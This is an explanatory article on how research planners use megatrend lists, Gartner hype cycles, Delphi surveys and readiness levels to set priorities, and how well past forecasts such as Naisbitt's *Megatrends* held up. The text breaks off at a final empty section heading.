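# Using megatrend lists, hype cycles and foresight to choose research priorities, and how well these sources have predicted technology

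## Trend sources and the two questions research planners ask of them

Trend sources are published lists, charts, surveys and indicators of where technology or society is heading. Governments, consultancies and research institutes produce many of them, and research planners at funding agencies, laboratories, ministries and companies use them to decide what to fund. This is part of a wider activity called foresight, which is organised work on possible futures to inform present decisions. Some foresight produces forecasts, ideally with a date and a probability, but much of it doesn't. For example, a team may write several scenarios without saying which is most likely.

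Research planners consult trend sources to learn which technologies will mature soon and which open problems deserve work. The first question is about timing, while the second is about what a solution would make possible and whether more money would make one more likely.

Solar cells show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Utilities already install silicon panels on a very large scale. Manufacturers are nearing the theoretical efficiency limit of the ordinary silicon cell, according to PV Tech's *A path to perovskite PV bankability*, so researchers have turned to tandem cells, which stack two light-absorbing materials. Perovskite, a family of crystals that factories might one day print cheaply in rolls, is a leading candidate for the second material. Perovskite cells improved fast in the laboratory, but they degrade, and full-sized modules fail in ways that small test cells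 do not. For instance, laser cutting during manufacture can damage the material, and a shadow across part of a panel can put a reverse voltage on the shaded cells.

Planners who ask only which technology is mature will pick silicon, where the basic cell has little efficiency left to gain. If they ask which problem matters, they may well pick the durability of perovskites, because a panel that fails early is a poor buy at almost any efficiency. Making large perovskite modules cheaply is another obstacle. The timing question still helps planners see where industry will probably carry on without public money and where new problems are about to appear. For example, cheap solar power makes research on storing electricity more valuable.

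Planners have often combined the two questions. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, reported a survey that asked experts to list breakthroughs they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, according to the US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*. An item could be left off such a list because it was unimportant or impossible, and readers could not tell which from the list alone. Many national foresight exercises of the 1990s took the questions in sequence instead. Physics World's *Living with foresight* (1998) describes how panels usually identified social and economic trends over the next 10 to 20 years, then worked back to the science that would meet the resulting needs.

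Japan's national survey asks separately how important a technology is and when it will arrive. The invitation to the twelfth edition, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), came from NISTEP, the science ministry's policy institute. The survey covered about 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055. For each topic, experts were asked about its importance, Japan's standing against other countries, when they expected it to arrive and what Japan should tackle first. Planners can use the answers on importance and timing together. An important topic that experts expect in the 2040s is a candidate for research, while an equally important one expected in three years may need standards or a buyer. The dates can later be checked against what happened, but the importance scores can't be checked in the same way because they record what experts value.

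### How the sources arose

Organised technology forecasting grew out of the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces, which reviewed wartime technology and proposed further research. RAND then developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024) write in *Foresight* that many countries neglected Delphi after harsh criticism in 1975, but Japan kept using it. The Tokyo Foundation dates the Japanese series from 1971, with a new survey every five years. In 1982 the consultant John Naisbitt started a popular branch of forecasting with his book *Megatrends*. According to a Christian Science Monitor profile from that year, also titled *Megatrends*, his staff searched more than 200 daily newspapers for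 patterns, and dozens of large companies paid $15,000 a year for the resulting quarterly. In 1984 John Irvine and Ben Martin's *Foresight in Science* compared how governments looked ahead when planning research. Cuhls and colleagues credit it with helping to start the wave of national exercises that reached Germany, Britain, France and South Korea in the 1990s. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research company Gartner, drew the first hype cycle in 1995. It places technologies on a curve of expectations that rises, falls and partly recovers.

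### Five kinds of source

These traditions are all still in use, and a planner will come across five kinds of source. They differ most in how easily anyone can tell when they are wrong.

| Kind of source | Who makes it | Time horizon | The claim | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatrend lists | Public foresight units, consultancies | A few decades | A driving force visible today will go on shaping the world | Seldom; most entries have no date or number |
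| Hype cycles | Gartner | From a couple of years to ten or more | A technology stands at a certain stage and will reach mainstream use within a certain time | Partly; the time band is checkable, the stage is a judgement |
| Expert surveys | Government institutes, academic groups | Up to about 30 years | An event will happen by a certain date, or with a certain probability | Yes, after the date, if the wording was exact |
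| Measured trends | Researchers, statistical and energy agencies | Years to a few decades | Cost or performance will go on changing at its past rate | Yes, number against number |
| Literature indicators | Research institutes, database companies | A few years | A research topic is growing unusually fast, or soon will | Yes for growth; much less for importance |

Megatrend lists, in the first row, are the loosest source, as the better publishers admit. The European Commission's *What is the Megatrends Hub* defines megatrends as long-term global forces that are observable now and likely to have a significant influence for a few decades. The Commission tracks 14 of them and presents the collection as a tool for reflection that conveys no official position. Such a list can help a planner notice a need, but it can't be scored as a technology forecast, because a trend such as population ageing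 could continue for thirty years without the planner's particular technology ever selling.

Literature indicators are the least familiar of the five outside research policy. Analysts count or map papers, patents and grants to find subjects on the rise. These kinds of source are also combined in practice. *第12回科学技術予測調査* (Kurogi, 2025), an overview of the Japanese survey, describes a map that NISTEP built from the text of 73,276 research grants. Staff then plotted on it more than 2,300 answers from experts about technologies they were watching, so the map combines a record of funded work with opinion about the future.

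### Maturity, adoption and the S-curve

"Mature" has at least two meanings in these sources, and confusing them can easily lead to misreading. Technical maturity is how reliably a technology performs its function. The fuel cells that made electricity aboard NASA's space shuttle were technically mature, but almost nobody owned one. Adoption is the share of the intended users who use a technology. If 30 of the 100 hospitals that could use a scanner have one, adoption is 30%.

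Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are the usual scale for technical maturity. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level version in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and the evidence needed to pass it. At level 1, researchers have reported a basic principle in a peer-reviewed publication. At level 2, someone has described an application, which is still speculative. At level 3, analysis and laboratory work have confirmed the key predictions, which establishes proof of concept. At level 4, a rough assembly of components works in the laboratory, and at level 5, a better one works under realistic conditions. At level 6, a high-fidelity prototype addresses the critical problems of scaling up. At level 7, a prototype works in the real operating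 environment, such as in the air or in orbit. At level 8, the finished product has passed its tests, and at level 9, it has worked on an actual mission.

From level 3 upwards, the evidence consists mostly of documented test results, so two people who disagree about a technology's level can look at the same reports, which is an advantage over a chart of expectations. But a level doesn't show how long further development will take. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which NASA regards as exceptionally fast. Perovskite solar cells took roughly a decade to get from level 1 to level 4. A level also applies to only one design. If an engineer had proposed a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cell, the new design would have started at level 1 while the old cell stayed at 9. Whether a field is mature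 therefore often has no single answer, and a planner does better to ask about a specific device and use.

High readiness does not imply wide use, either. A 2024 G20 working paper, which applies the scale to clean energy, notes that buyers can already order the most mature technologies, even when deployment has barely begun. Trend sources do not always separate the two. Gartner (2025) says its hype cycles show both the maturity and adoption of technologies, but a single position on a curve cannot show when one is far ahead of the other.

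Adoption tends to follow an S-curve. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. The commonest formula is the logistic curve:

adoption at time *t* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the time when adoption reaches half of the ceiling, and *k* sets the speed. With a ceiling of 100% and a *k* of 0.5 per year, adoption takes 4.8 years to climb from 1% to 10%, but only 4.4 years to go from 10% to 50%, and another 4.4 to reach 90%. An observer in the early years sees little growth and may dismiss the technology just before adoption starts to rise quickly.

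The opposite mistake is as easy to make, because early growth is almost purely exponential and the data contain very little information about the ceiling. For example, suppose two technologies have the same *k*, but one will eventually reach every user and the other only 10% of them, with the second reaching its midpoint about 4.6 years sooner. When the first is at 1% adoption, the second is at about 0.9%. Forecasters could not tell them apart from ordinary data at that point, even though the first will end up ten times as large. Forecasters who fit S-curves therefore need a separate basis for the ceiling, such as a count of possible users. Performance can also follow an S-curve as it approaches a physical limit, as the efficiency of silicon cells does.

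### Base rates, calibration and remembered successes

Base rates and calibration help in judging how far to trust a forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group, before considering the details of a particular case. If 20 of 100 earlier battery chemistries at the same stage reached the market within ten years, the base rate for the next one is 20%. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance will occur. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who gave each of those 100 batteries a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them.

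The National Academies question whether accuracy is the right test of a forecast. They consider a forecast successful if it leads to better decisions than would have been made without it. An inaccurate forecast can pass this test, because a warning may lead a government to prevent what was predicted. The argument is persuasive for a single forecast, but the test is harder to apply to a source that a planner consults every year. Anyone can compare old forecasts with events, but nobody can know how the decade would have gone without them. The Academies concede that judging the decisions also requires hindsight.

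People tend to judge a source by the correct predictions they remember. Naisbitt's *Megatrends*, which sold more than 8 million copies, is remembered for describing a shift from an industrial economy to one that runs on information, with computers in homes and shops everywhere. It also suggested that businesses would come to value long-term planning over short-term gain, which Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2021), quoting a newspaper, lists among the ideas that proved wrong. In the 1982 profile, Naisbitt predicted an American labour shortage, probably within five years, and said it no longer mattered who was president. A reader could check the labour prediction because it has a rough date, but it is unclear how anyone would score the claim about the president.

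People find it hard to discount selected examples, even when they know the examples were selected. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) chose five start-ups worth over a billion dollars, each with both graduates and dropouts among its founders. They showed some participants only the founders who had graduated from college and others only those who had dropped out. The participants acknowledged that the examples were one-sided, then bet on whether a graduate's or a dropout's company was more likely to reach a billion dollars, with a bonus at stake. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates. The experiment didn't test technology forecasts, but a publisher's page of past successes also presents true examples and leaves out the failures.

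Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) shows this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts by professional economists. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to a promising signal predict them often and are occasionally right, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains.

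Suppose, for example, that 5 of every 100 new technologies become big hits, and that a forecaster picks 30 of the 100 at random. The forecaster has about an 84% chance of picking at least one hit, though on average 28 or 29 of the 30 picks will be wrong. Another forecaster who gave each technology a 5% chance would be well calibrated but would have no successful pick to advertise. To tell a skilled source from a lucky one, a planner needs every dated prediction the source has made, the important technologies it never mentioned, and the base rate for comparison.

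## Using megatrend lists to decide what research should serve

Megatrend lists are most useful when a planner is deciding which needs research should serve, before they have a particular technology in mind. The lists contain few predictions with dates, so a planner has to judge them mainly by how their publishers make them and by whether the world moved in the directions that older lists described.

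### How publishers compile a list

The European Commission's list has 14 entries: technological change and hyperconnectivity, resource scarcity, work, security, climate change and environmental degradation, urbanisation, education, inequality, the growing influence of the East and South, consumption, demographic imbalances, new governing systems, migration, and health. Each must fit the Commission's definition of a megatrend, which sets no numerical threshold. Staff at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ask experts from its research teams to collect figures and other evidence on each trend. The Commission says the staff then summarise how the trend has developed, what different groups expect of it and what it might imply.

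*Our Future World* (Naughtin, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, identify megatrends. They gather smaller trends from academic papers, industry reports, newspapers and interviews, drop the poorly supported ones and group those that share causes or effects. This produced seven megatrends for the period to 2042, but the number depends heavily on the grouping. For instance, the Commission puts ageing under demographic imbalances, while CSIRO puts it under health, alongside pandemics and mental illness.

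Some megatrend lists summarise other lists. For *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures*, a Cardiff University report, Rostami-Tabar and Madden (2026) used Google NotebookLM, an AI research tool, to extract up to ten trends from each of ten existing trend documents. After checking the results by hand, they had 67 trends. They sorted these into social, technological, economic, environmental and political trends and chose five for each category, favouring the ones that came up most often. The total of 25 therefore follows from the decision to list five per category, and a category would have ended up with five whether it had three strong trends or eight.

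### Whether agreement between lists is evidence

All three lists include climate change, ageing, pressure on resources and the spread of digital technology. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the publishers read one another. The ten documents behind the Cardiff list include a European Commission foresight report and another from ESPAS, the joint foresight system of the EU institutions. A trend that officials in Brussels favour could enter the Cardiff list through both reports without any new evidence for it. Another of the ten is an internal Cardiff report, and Rostami-Tabar and Madden acknowledge that their selection leans towards Western governments. Older comparisons also have overlapping sources. ESPAS had commissioned four of the 15 lists in *Global megatrends assessment* (2015), a review for the European Environment Agency.

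Megatrend reports even reuse definitions. The Cardiff report takes one from a 2016 OECD horizon scan, which describes megatrends as large changes that form slowly and then have a lasting influence. The marketing scholar Philip Kotler had used nearly the same words in 2002.

Publishers also share data. The European Commission expects the world population to reach 9.7 billion by 2050 and 10.9 billion by 2100, the same figures as in the United Nations' 2019 projections. The UN has since cut its figure for 2100 to about 10.2 billion. Lists that rely on the same UN projections count as a single piece of evidence, so a planner learns more by checking the latest projections than by counting how many lists agree.

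Disagreements between lists can be more informative. The US National Intelligence Council and ESPAS both treat democratic decline as a global trend, but Britain's environment department found too little evidence that it is happening worldwide. The lists also differ on whether China already has the largest economy. The Commission says it does, while Rostami-Tabar and Madden cite a projection that it will overtake the United States. This is probably because China's economy is larger after adjusting for local prices but smaller at market exchange rates. A planner who notices the conflict can ask which measure matters for the research being considered.

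### The Commission's workshop

The Commission offers a half-day workshop for applying its list to a policy or problem. Hakami, Ghiran and colleagues, in *The Megatrends Hub*, set out ten steps:

1. Participants introduce themselves, and each suggests an issue.
2. The group chooses one issue.
3. Participants take three or four megatrend cards at random, with matching icons.
4. Each person decides alone where the icons belong on a poster with two axes. One axis is the trend's relevance to the issue, and the other is how well the people concerned already understand its influence.
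5. The group compares these positions and discusses them.
6. It picks out the trends with high relevance but low or medium awareness.
7. It writes down their short-term and long-term consequences for the issue.
8. It draws links between the trends and counts how many lead into and out of each one.
9. It turns the less relevant trends into wild cards by asking what would make them highly disruptive.
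10. It fills in a reporting template.

Each card has a question to start the discussion. For example, the question on the urbanisation card is what role cities will play in the issue, and the one on the security card is whether anyone could turn it into a weapon. Participants start by placing the icons on their own, which makes them less likely to follow whoever speaks first. Delphi surveys keep answers anonymous for a similar reason.

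Research planners may want to change two of the steps. A group that draws only four of the 14 cards has a 71% chance of missing any given trend, yet the Commission says the method's main benefit is that it lets people consider all the relevant megatrends together. Dealing out all 14 cards would be safer. Step 6 suits officials checking a policy for blind spots, but it could mislead a research funder. People in health care already know that the population is ageing, so the group would probably set that card aside, even though many of the needs ageing creates have no good solution. A funder could replace the awareness axis with a rough estimate of how much research is already under way.

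### From a megatrend to a research question

Suppose a regional health funder starts with ageing. The European Commission lists several consequences, including a smaller workforce and higher spending on health care and pensions. The funder decides to look at home care. Local planners expect the number of people who need it to grow by 50% by 2040 and the number of care workers to fall by 10%. If nothing else changes, each person will get 40% less of a carer's time (0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6).

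That gives the funder a need and a figure for its size. Staff then learn that many visits require two carers because one person can't safely lift somebody out of bed. Their research question becomes whether one carer with a new lifting aid can do the work of two without more injuries. A trial could answer it by recording injuries, visit length and whether the people receiving care accept the device.

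The funder made a choice at every step, and another funder could reasonably have chosen differently.

| Step | The funder's choice | Another reasonable choice | Research it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Too few carers | Higher hospital spending | Preventing chronic disease |
| Need | Less labour per visit | More people willing to do care work | Pay, training and working conditions |
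| Whose need comes first | Care services, which must cover all visits | Older people who live alone and want company | Loneliness |
| Research question | A lifting aid for one carer | Exercise that helps people get up unaided | Trials of strength training |

A single trend can support opposite priorities. Faced with an ageing population and a shortage of carers, one funder might pay for machines that reduce the human work in each visit, while another might want to protect human contact and study how to recruit more carers. To choose between them, planners need evidence about what works in care and a judgement about what a good old age involves.

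The European Commission's cards on resources lead to a similar conflict. The Commission expects the world's consumer class to grow by 1.3 billion people by 2030, to 4.8 billion, but it also calls for lower consumption in rich countries. Rostami-Tabar and Madden report a projection that demand for lithium, which most electric car batteries contain, will rise 800% by 2040. That projection could equally justify research on extracting lithium more cheaply or on how cities might manage with fewer cars, which would avoid some of the extra demand.

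A planner can test how much a megatrend contributed to the choice of a project by trying to justify the same project with a different megatrend. If urbanisation or inequality supports the lifting aid just as well as ageing does, ageing was probably added to justify a project that somebody already wanted. Recording the rejected alternatives also helps, because planners can include them when they later score research questions against one another.

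### How Naisbitt's ten shifts turned out

John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* described ten shifts in American society in 1982, so it is old enough to judge. Naisbitt reasoned that newspapers have a fixed amount of space for news, so one subject can gain space only if another loses it, and he took these changes in coverage to reflect changes in society. Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, mocks this method for assuming that editors' own priorities never change. Luu found Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, but better on the general picture than those of almost any other futurist in the review. A writer for D Magazine, a Dallas city magazine, opened the book 25 years later expecting to laugh at it, but called the list remarkable.

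As most of the shifts have no date or number, the fairest test is whether things moved in the direction Naisbitt described.

| Shift | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial to information society | Computers and information work spread through the economy | Right, but already under way |
| Forced technology to "high tech/high touch" | Technology spread, but it is unclear how much human contact would confirm the claim | Too vague to score |
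| National to world economy | Trade grew as a share of output into the 2000s, then stalled or fell in several countries | Right for about 25 years |
| Short-term to long-term thinking | Companies and governments remain under pressure for quick results | Wrong |
| Centralisation to decentralisation | The internet let anyone publish, but a few companies came to dominate digital markets | Mixed |
| Institutional help to self-help | Home schooling grew, but so did public spending on pensions and health care | Mixed |
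| Representative to participatory democracy | Elected bodies still make most decisions, and many citizens feel ignored | Mostly wrong |
| Hierarchies to networks | Online networks spread, but large companies did not give way to small units | Mixed |
| North to south in the United States | Texas and Florida more than doubled their populations between 1980 and 2020 | Right |
| Either/or to multiple options | Consumers gained far more choice of products and media | Right, but vague |

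Four shifts went in the direction Naisbitt predicted, at least for a couple of decades. Three had mixed results, two were largely wrong and one is too vague to score. Other judges might score a few of these differently, because his wording is so loose.

The successes were mostly changes people could already see. Naisbitt (1982), in *Excerpts from Megatrends*, wrote that the information society had been well under way by the late 1950s and that more than 60% of Americans already worked with information. Anyone who assumed visible trends would continue would have done about as well. The two clearest failures, on long-term thinking and participatory democracy, look more like hopes about how people would behave. The headline of a 2015 interview with Naisbitt in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a German political journal, was a complaint that horizons mostly extend only to the next election.

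Naisbitt made a few predictions with numbers. For example, he expected textile employment in Hong Kong to fall by 25% by 2000 and China to become the leading producer. He was right that employment in Hong Kong would fall, but it fell much further than he predicted as factories moved to the mainland.

### The record of later lists

CSIRO published a list of megatrends in 2012 and revised it in 2022. Several of the 2012 expectations held up. Australian Geographic's *These megatrends will shape Australia's future* notes that biodiversity has kept declining, rich countries have aged and the world economy's centre has continued to move east. But CSIRO had presented the rise of Asia mainly as an opportunity, and by 2022 it was writing about disrupted trade and military spending. Hajkowicz and Naughtin (2022), in *Report identifies seven 'global megatrends' shaping the 21st century*, acknowledge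 that pandemics had been a footnote in their earlier work. The world had been through an influenza pandemic only three years before the 2012 list, so Australian Geographic is too generous when it puts COVID-19 among the developments that people could barely have guessed at in 2012.

CSIRO's comparison of its 2012 and 2022 megatrends makes its 2012 list look more complete than it was. Naughtin and colleagues pair each 2022 megatrend with one from 2012, and they name "the innovation imperative" as the forerunner of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. But the EEA review lists only six megatrends in the 2012 edition, and the innovation imperative is not among them. Hajkowicz published a book about seven megatrends in 2015, so CSIRO probably added the seventh between the two dates. The original edition is therefore a safer source for checking a publisher's record, since a later summary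 may have changed the list.

The US National Intelligence Council has published its *Global Trends* reports about every four years since 1997. Before the 2012 edition, it commissioned academics to review the four earlier ones. The reviewers found that the reports had correctly predicted the rise of China and the relative decline of Russia, but had repeatedly underestimated how fast China's power would grow. They also thought the series' focus on trends suggested too much continuity, and that it should pay more attention to crises. The 2012 edition discussed possible shocks, including a severe pandemic, separately from its four megatrends. It also predicted that the United States would become energy independent, and in 2019 the country exported more energy than it imported.

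These reviews assess accuracy, and there is much less evidence on whether the lists improve decisions. The EEA review recorded no evaluation of how people had used either CSIRO's 2012 list or that year's *Global Trends*. Naughtin and colleagues give the example of GPT, an Australian property company that used megatrends to guide A$1.2 billion of investment in warehouses and logistics. They credit this with a 12.7% rise in net operating income, but they don't compare GPT with companies that invested in warehouses without reading the list, or with companies that made bad investments based on it.

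Publishers take a bigger risk when they name a particular technology. On a card from about 2023, the European Commission wrote that the emergence of the metaverse was "presenting new realities". The metaverse was supposed to be a network of shared virtual worlds where people would work, shop and meet. Facebook had renamed itself Meta in 2021 to reflect its plan to build it. In March 2023 Disney closed its metaverse unit and Microsoft shut down AltspaceVR, its virtual meeting place. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost about $16 billion that year. Games set in virtual worlds stayed popular, but working and socialising in a headset did not become common.

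The European Commission's *Megatrends Hub* still had the same 14 entries in November 2025 as in January 2023. One of them, accelerating technological change, is so broad that it can stay on the list even if almost any given technology fails.

### Criticisms and the uses that survive them

The futurist Richard Slaughter criticised Naisbitt's books in 1993 for promoting the free market while appearing only to describe change. A master's thesis on images of the future summarises this critique and argues that it still applies to many megatrend lists. The concept of a megatrend has no theory behind it, and the lists mostly describe the present. They also group smaller trends without examining how they interact.

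In *Beyond the Mundane*, Slaughter (2004) says futures work should question assumptions such as "growth is good". The workshop cards show why this matters for research. On the card for growing consumerism, Hakami and colleagues ask what new markets the demand could create. A group that follows this prompt will think of products to develop before it considers whether people could live well while buying less.

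In 2013, Victoria von Groddeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz described megatrends as "empty signifiers", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for words that people with different aims can unite behind because the words have no fixed meaning. "Digitalisation", for example, could bring a hospital, a bank and an army into the same programme, although each wants something different from it. A shared word can help to start a discussion, but it may hide disagreement about what to fund.

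Publishers usually reply that their lists are meant to frame discussion. The European Commission presents its hub this way, and Rostami-Tabar and Madden say that trends are not predictions. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts*, defends futurists in general by distinguishing predicting that something will or won't happen by a certain date from forecasting how likely it is within a certain period. Most megatrend entries give neither a likelihood nor a period, so this defence doesn't cover them.

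The reply is reasonable for a workshop, where even a doubtful trend may lead someone to notice a need, but it is weaker when a list helps to decide spending. Naughtin and colleagues say that CSIRO uses megatrends to help ensure that every research dollar brings the greatest benefit, and a claim like that needs evidence about results. A publisher that declines to make predictions also cannot fairly take credit when trends on its list come true.

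Lists are most reliable where something physical or biological keeps the trend going. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2045 is already alive, so statisticians can estimate their number fairly well, with migration and death rates as the main uncertainties. Projections for 2100 are much weaker because they depend on people who have not yet been born. The European Commission points out that the climate would continue to change even if all human emissions stopped, so research on coping with heat and floods will be useful under almost any climate policy. World trade had also seemed likely to keep growing, but governments and companies could change course, and in several countries it stalled. Before relying on a trend, a planner should therefore ask what would have to happen for it to stop.

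Even a reliable trend is a poor guide to when a technology will arrive. The futurist Patrick Dixon has written that all reliable long-range forecasting is based on megatrends. In a 1998 book, he predicted that homes would have a huge number of telephone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. Communication kept getting cheaper, but people bought mobile phones and broadband instead. Luu judged about 10% of Dixon's predictions from that book to be correct.

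## How a Gartner hype cycle is made and how to read one

Megatrend lists rarely indicate when a particular technology will be ready. Gartner's hype cycles are the best-known attempt to estimate this. Each chart places a few dozen technologies from one field on the same curve. Gartner updates more than 100 of these charts every year, mainly for companies deciding when to buy. Research planners can use them too, if they know what a position on the curve means and how Gartner's analysts choose it.

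### Where the curve came from

The idea behind the chart is that publicity for a technology peaks before the technology becomes useful. Howard Fosdick, a computing consultant, had already drawn this as two curves in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (1992), one for how useful a technology was to companies' computing departments and one for how much attention it got. For example, IBM's DB2 database got the most publicity between 1983 and 1985, but its first usable version didn't come out until 1987, and it dominated its market by 1990. Fosdick conceded that he couldn't support the curves with measurements.

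Jackie Fenn drew Gartner's version in 1995, in her first year at the company. Fosdick complains that Gartner often used his idea without crediting him, and Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain, also writes that Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph. Fenn's own account appears in *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026), a study of how analysts and technology companies manage expectations. She told Pollock and Williams that she had noticed the same rise and fall in one technology after another, and that John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* inspired the names of the stages. The chart became famous after a colleague used it in 1999 to predict the dot-com crash. Fenn regards this as validation, although it is only one remembered success.

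Fenn's chart combines two curves into a single line. The first is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rise with publicity and fall with disappointment, and the second is an S-curve of the technology's performance. Height therefore shows how excited people are on the left of the chart and how useful the technology has proved on the right. Fosdick's separate curves let a reader compare excitement and usefulness in the same year, which Gartner's single line does not.

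Heights also don't show which of two technologies is getting more attention, because each technology has its own vertical scale, as *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) explains. Mesh networks, which interested few companies apart from wireless operators, could be at their peak and still get less publicity than video on demand usually got.

### The five phases

Linden and Fenn give signs for recognising each phase. Gartner has since renamed the first phase the "innovation trigger", and its current public definitions leave out the adoption figures.

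| Phase | What happens | State of the products | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes | Practically none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage and start-ups multiply, then problems appear | Expensive first versions that need a lot of customising | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail publicly, and suppliers merge or close | Survivors improve their products with early customers' feedback | Under 5% |
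| Slope of enlightenment | More companies learn where the technology helps | Second and third generations | From under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | Products that work out of the box | About 30% and rising |

The chart's peak and trough thus cover a period when fewer than 5% of the intended users have the technology. The chart ends just as widespread use begins. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a *k* of 0.5 per year, adoption takes about four years to go from 5% to 30%, then another six to reach 90%. A planner who assumes that nearly everyone uses a technology once it reaches the plateau could be several years too early.

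The 30% is a share of the intended users, and that group can change. The makers of the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, first promoted it as transport for everybody. Davidson (2009), in *A model for picking technology winners?*, notes that it ended up with warehouse staff, police officers and guided tours. Such a product has barely started along the curve if the intended users are all commuters, but it might be close to the plateau if they are tour operators. Planners should write down who the intended users are when they first consult a chart, so that they notice if a technology reaches 30% in a later edition only because the chart counts a smaller group.

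### Three speeds

Technologies cross the chart at different speeds. Linden and Fenn say that normal ones take five to eight years, while "fast-track" ones take two to four and may skip the peak and trough, as text messaging did. Fast-track technologies tend to be valuable and easy to use, have several strong suppliers, and run on equipment that people already own.

"Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, needed 10 to 15 years to spread from universities to ordinary companies, partly because too few programmers had the skills. Other causes of delay include unsolved problems in basic science, new regulation, and the need for new infrastructure, such as a network to distribute fuel for fuel cells.

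This list of causes is probably more useful to a research planner than the speeds. A research grant might help if a technology is slow because of basic science, but more laboratory work may make little difference if it needs fuel stations or a change in the law.

These speeds are approximate. Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a public summary of its Chinese-language chart on AI agents, says that innovations often take three to five years to move through the cycle. That is faster than the normal speed given in 2003, but neither document includes data to show whether technologies have sped up or Gartner has changed how it counts.

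### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts decide each technology's position by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, they rely mostly on the amount of hype at first, because they know little about how well the technology works. They give hype less weight as evidence about performance and adoption comes in.

Pollock and Williams interviewed analysts about how they reach this consensus. Each technology is a dot on the chart, and a different analyst may be responsible for each dot. One analyst recalled being responsible for four or five dots out of about 25. Analysts place their dots using briefings from vendors (the companies selling the technology), conversations with clients, financial forecasts, press coverage and Google Trends. They then defend their placements in a series of calls, where colleagues ask for evidence. The same analyst thought that 50 or 60 people debated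 a typical chart, and that as many as 400 debated some.

This review can catch one analyst's mistake, but it is probably less likely to catch mistakes that many analysts share. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that people naturally think the things they study are more advanced than they are. Less experienced analysts also tend to feel they should move their dots every year, sometimes without evidence that more people are using the technology.

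Dots sometimes move backwards, although the same analyst said they never do, because moving one back would amount to admitting an error. Gartner moved cloud AI services back in 2024 after advancing them in 2023, and BigDATAwire, a technology news site, reported that artificial general intelligence moved back in 2025. Because analysts are reluctant to move dots back, a backward step may be better evidence than a small step forward.

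The same technology can also have different positions on different charts. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centres but in the trough for desktop computers. This makes sense because a call centre needs to recognise only a limited set of requests, while an office worker may dictate anything. A planner should therefore use the chart closest to the intended application and always name the chart when quoting a position.

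Readers can infer little about a technology from its absence from a chart. Gartner (2018) reduced more than 2,000 technologies to 35 for that year's chart of emerging technologies, choosing those it considered promising sources of competitive advantage over the next five to ten years. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that entries now stay for at most three years, to make room for new ones. A technology may therefore disappear because it failed, succeeded or reached the three-year limit. BigDATAwire found that generative AI was no longer on the 2025 chart, although hundreds of millions of people were using it.

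### Time to the plateau and the priority matrix

Each dot has a symbol showing how long Gartner expects the technology to take to reach the plateau. The options are less than two years, two to five years, five to ten years, more than ten years, and "obsolete before plateau", for a technology that Gartner expects to fail or lose to a competitor first. Gartner judges this separately from the dot's position on the curve, so two technologies side by side at the peak may have very different times to plateau.

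The symbols are easier to check than the positions because they imply dates. Design News' *These Are the Most Hyped Technologies of 2018* (2018) reported that Gartner gave 5G mobile networks two to five years in August 2018. By the 2003 definition, 5G adoption should have reached about 30% of the intended users between August 2020 and August 2023. A planner would still have to decide whether the users are phone owners, network operators or factories, and in which countries. A forecast of "more than ten years" is harder to test because nobody can confirm it for a decade. If entries leave the chart after three years, most of the longer forecasts also come due after the technology has been removed.

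Hype cycle reports also contain a priority matrix, which sorts the same technologies by expected benefit and by years to mainstream adoption. Gartner uses four levels of benefit. Transformational technologies change how whole industries work, and high-benefit ones bring large revenue gains or savings. Moderate-benefit ones improve existing processes a little. Low-benefit ones may make something more pleasant to use, but companies will struggle to make money from it.

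A company would normally start with technologies that have high benefits and short waits. A research funder may find more to do among those with high benefits and long waits, because some obstacles could be research problems. The ratings measure benefit to businesses. A new lifting aid for home carers might get a low rating because care services can't pay much for it, even if it prevented thousands of back injuries.

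### Gartner's advice against ranking with the chart

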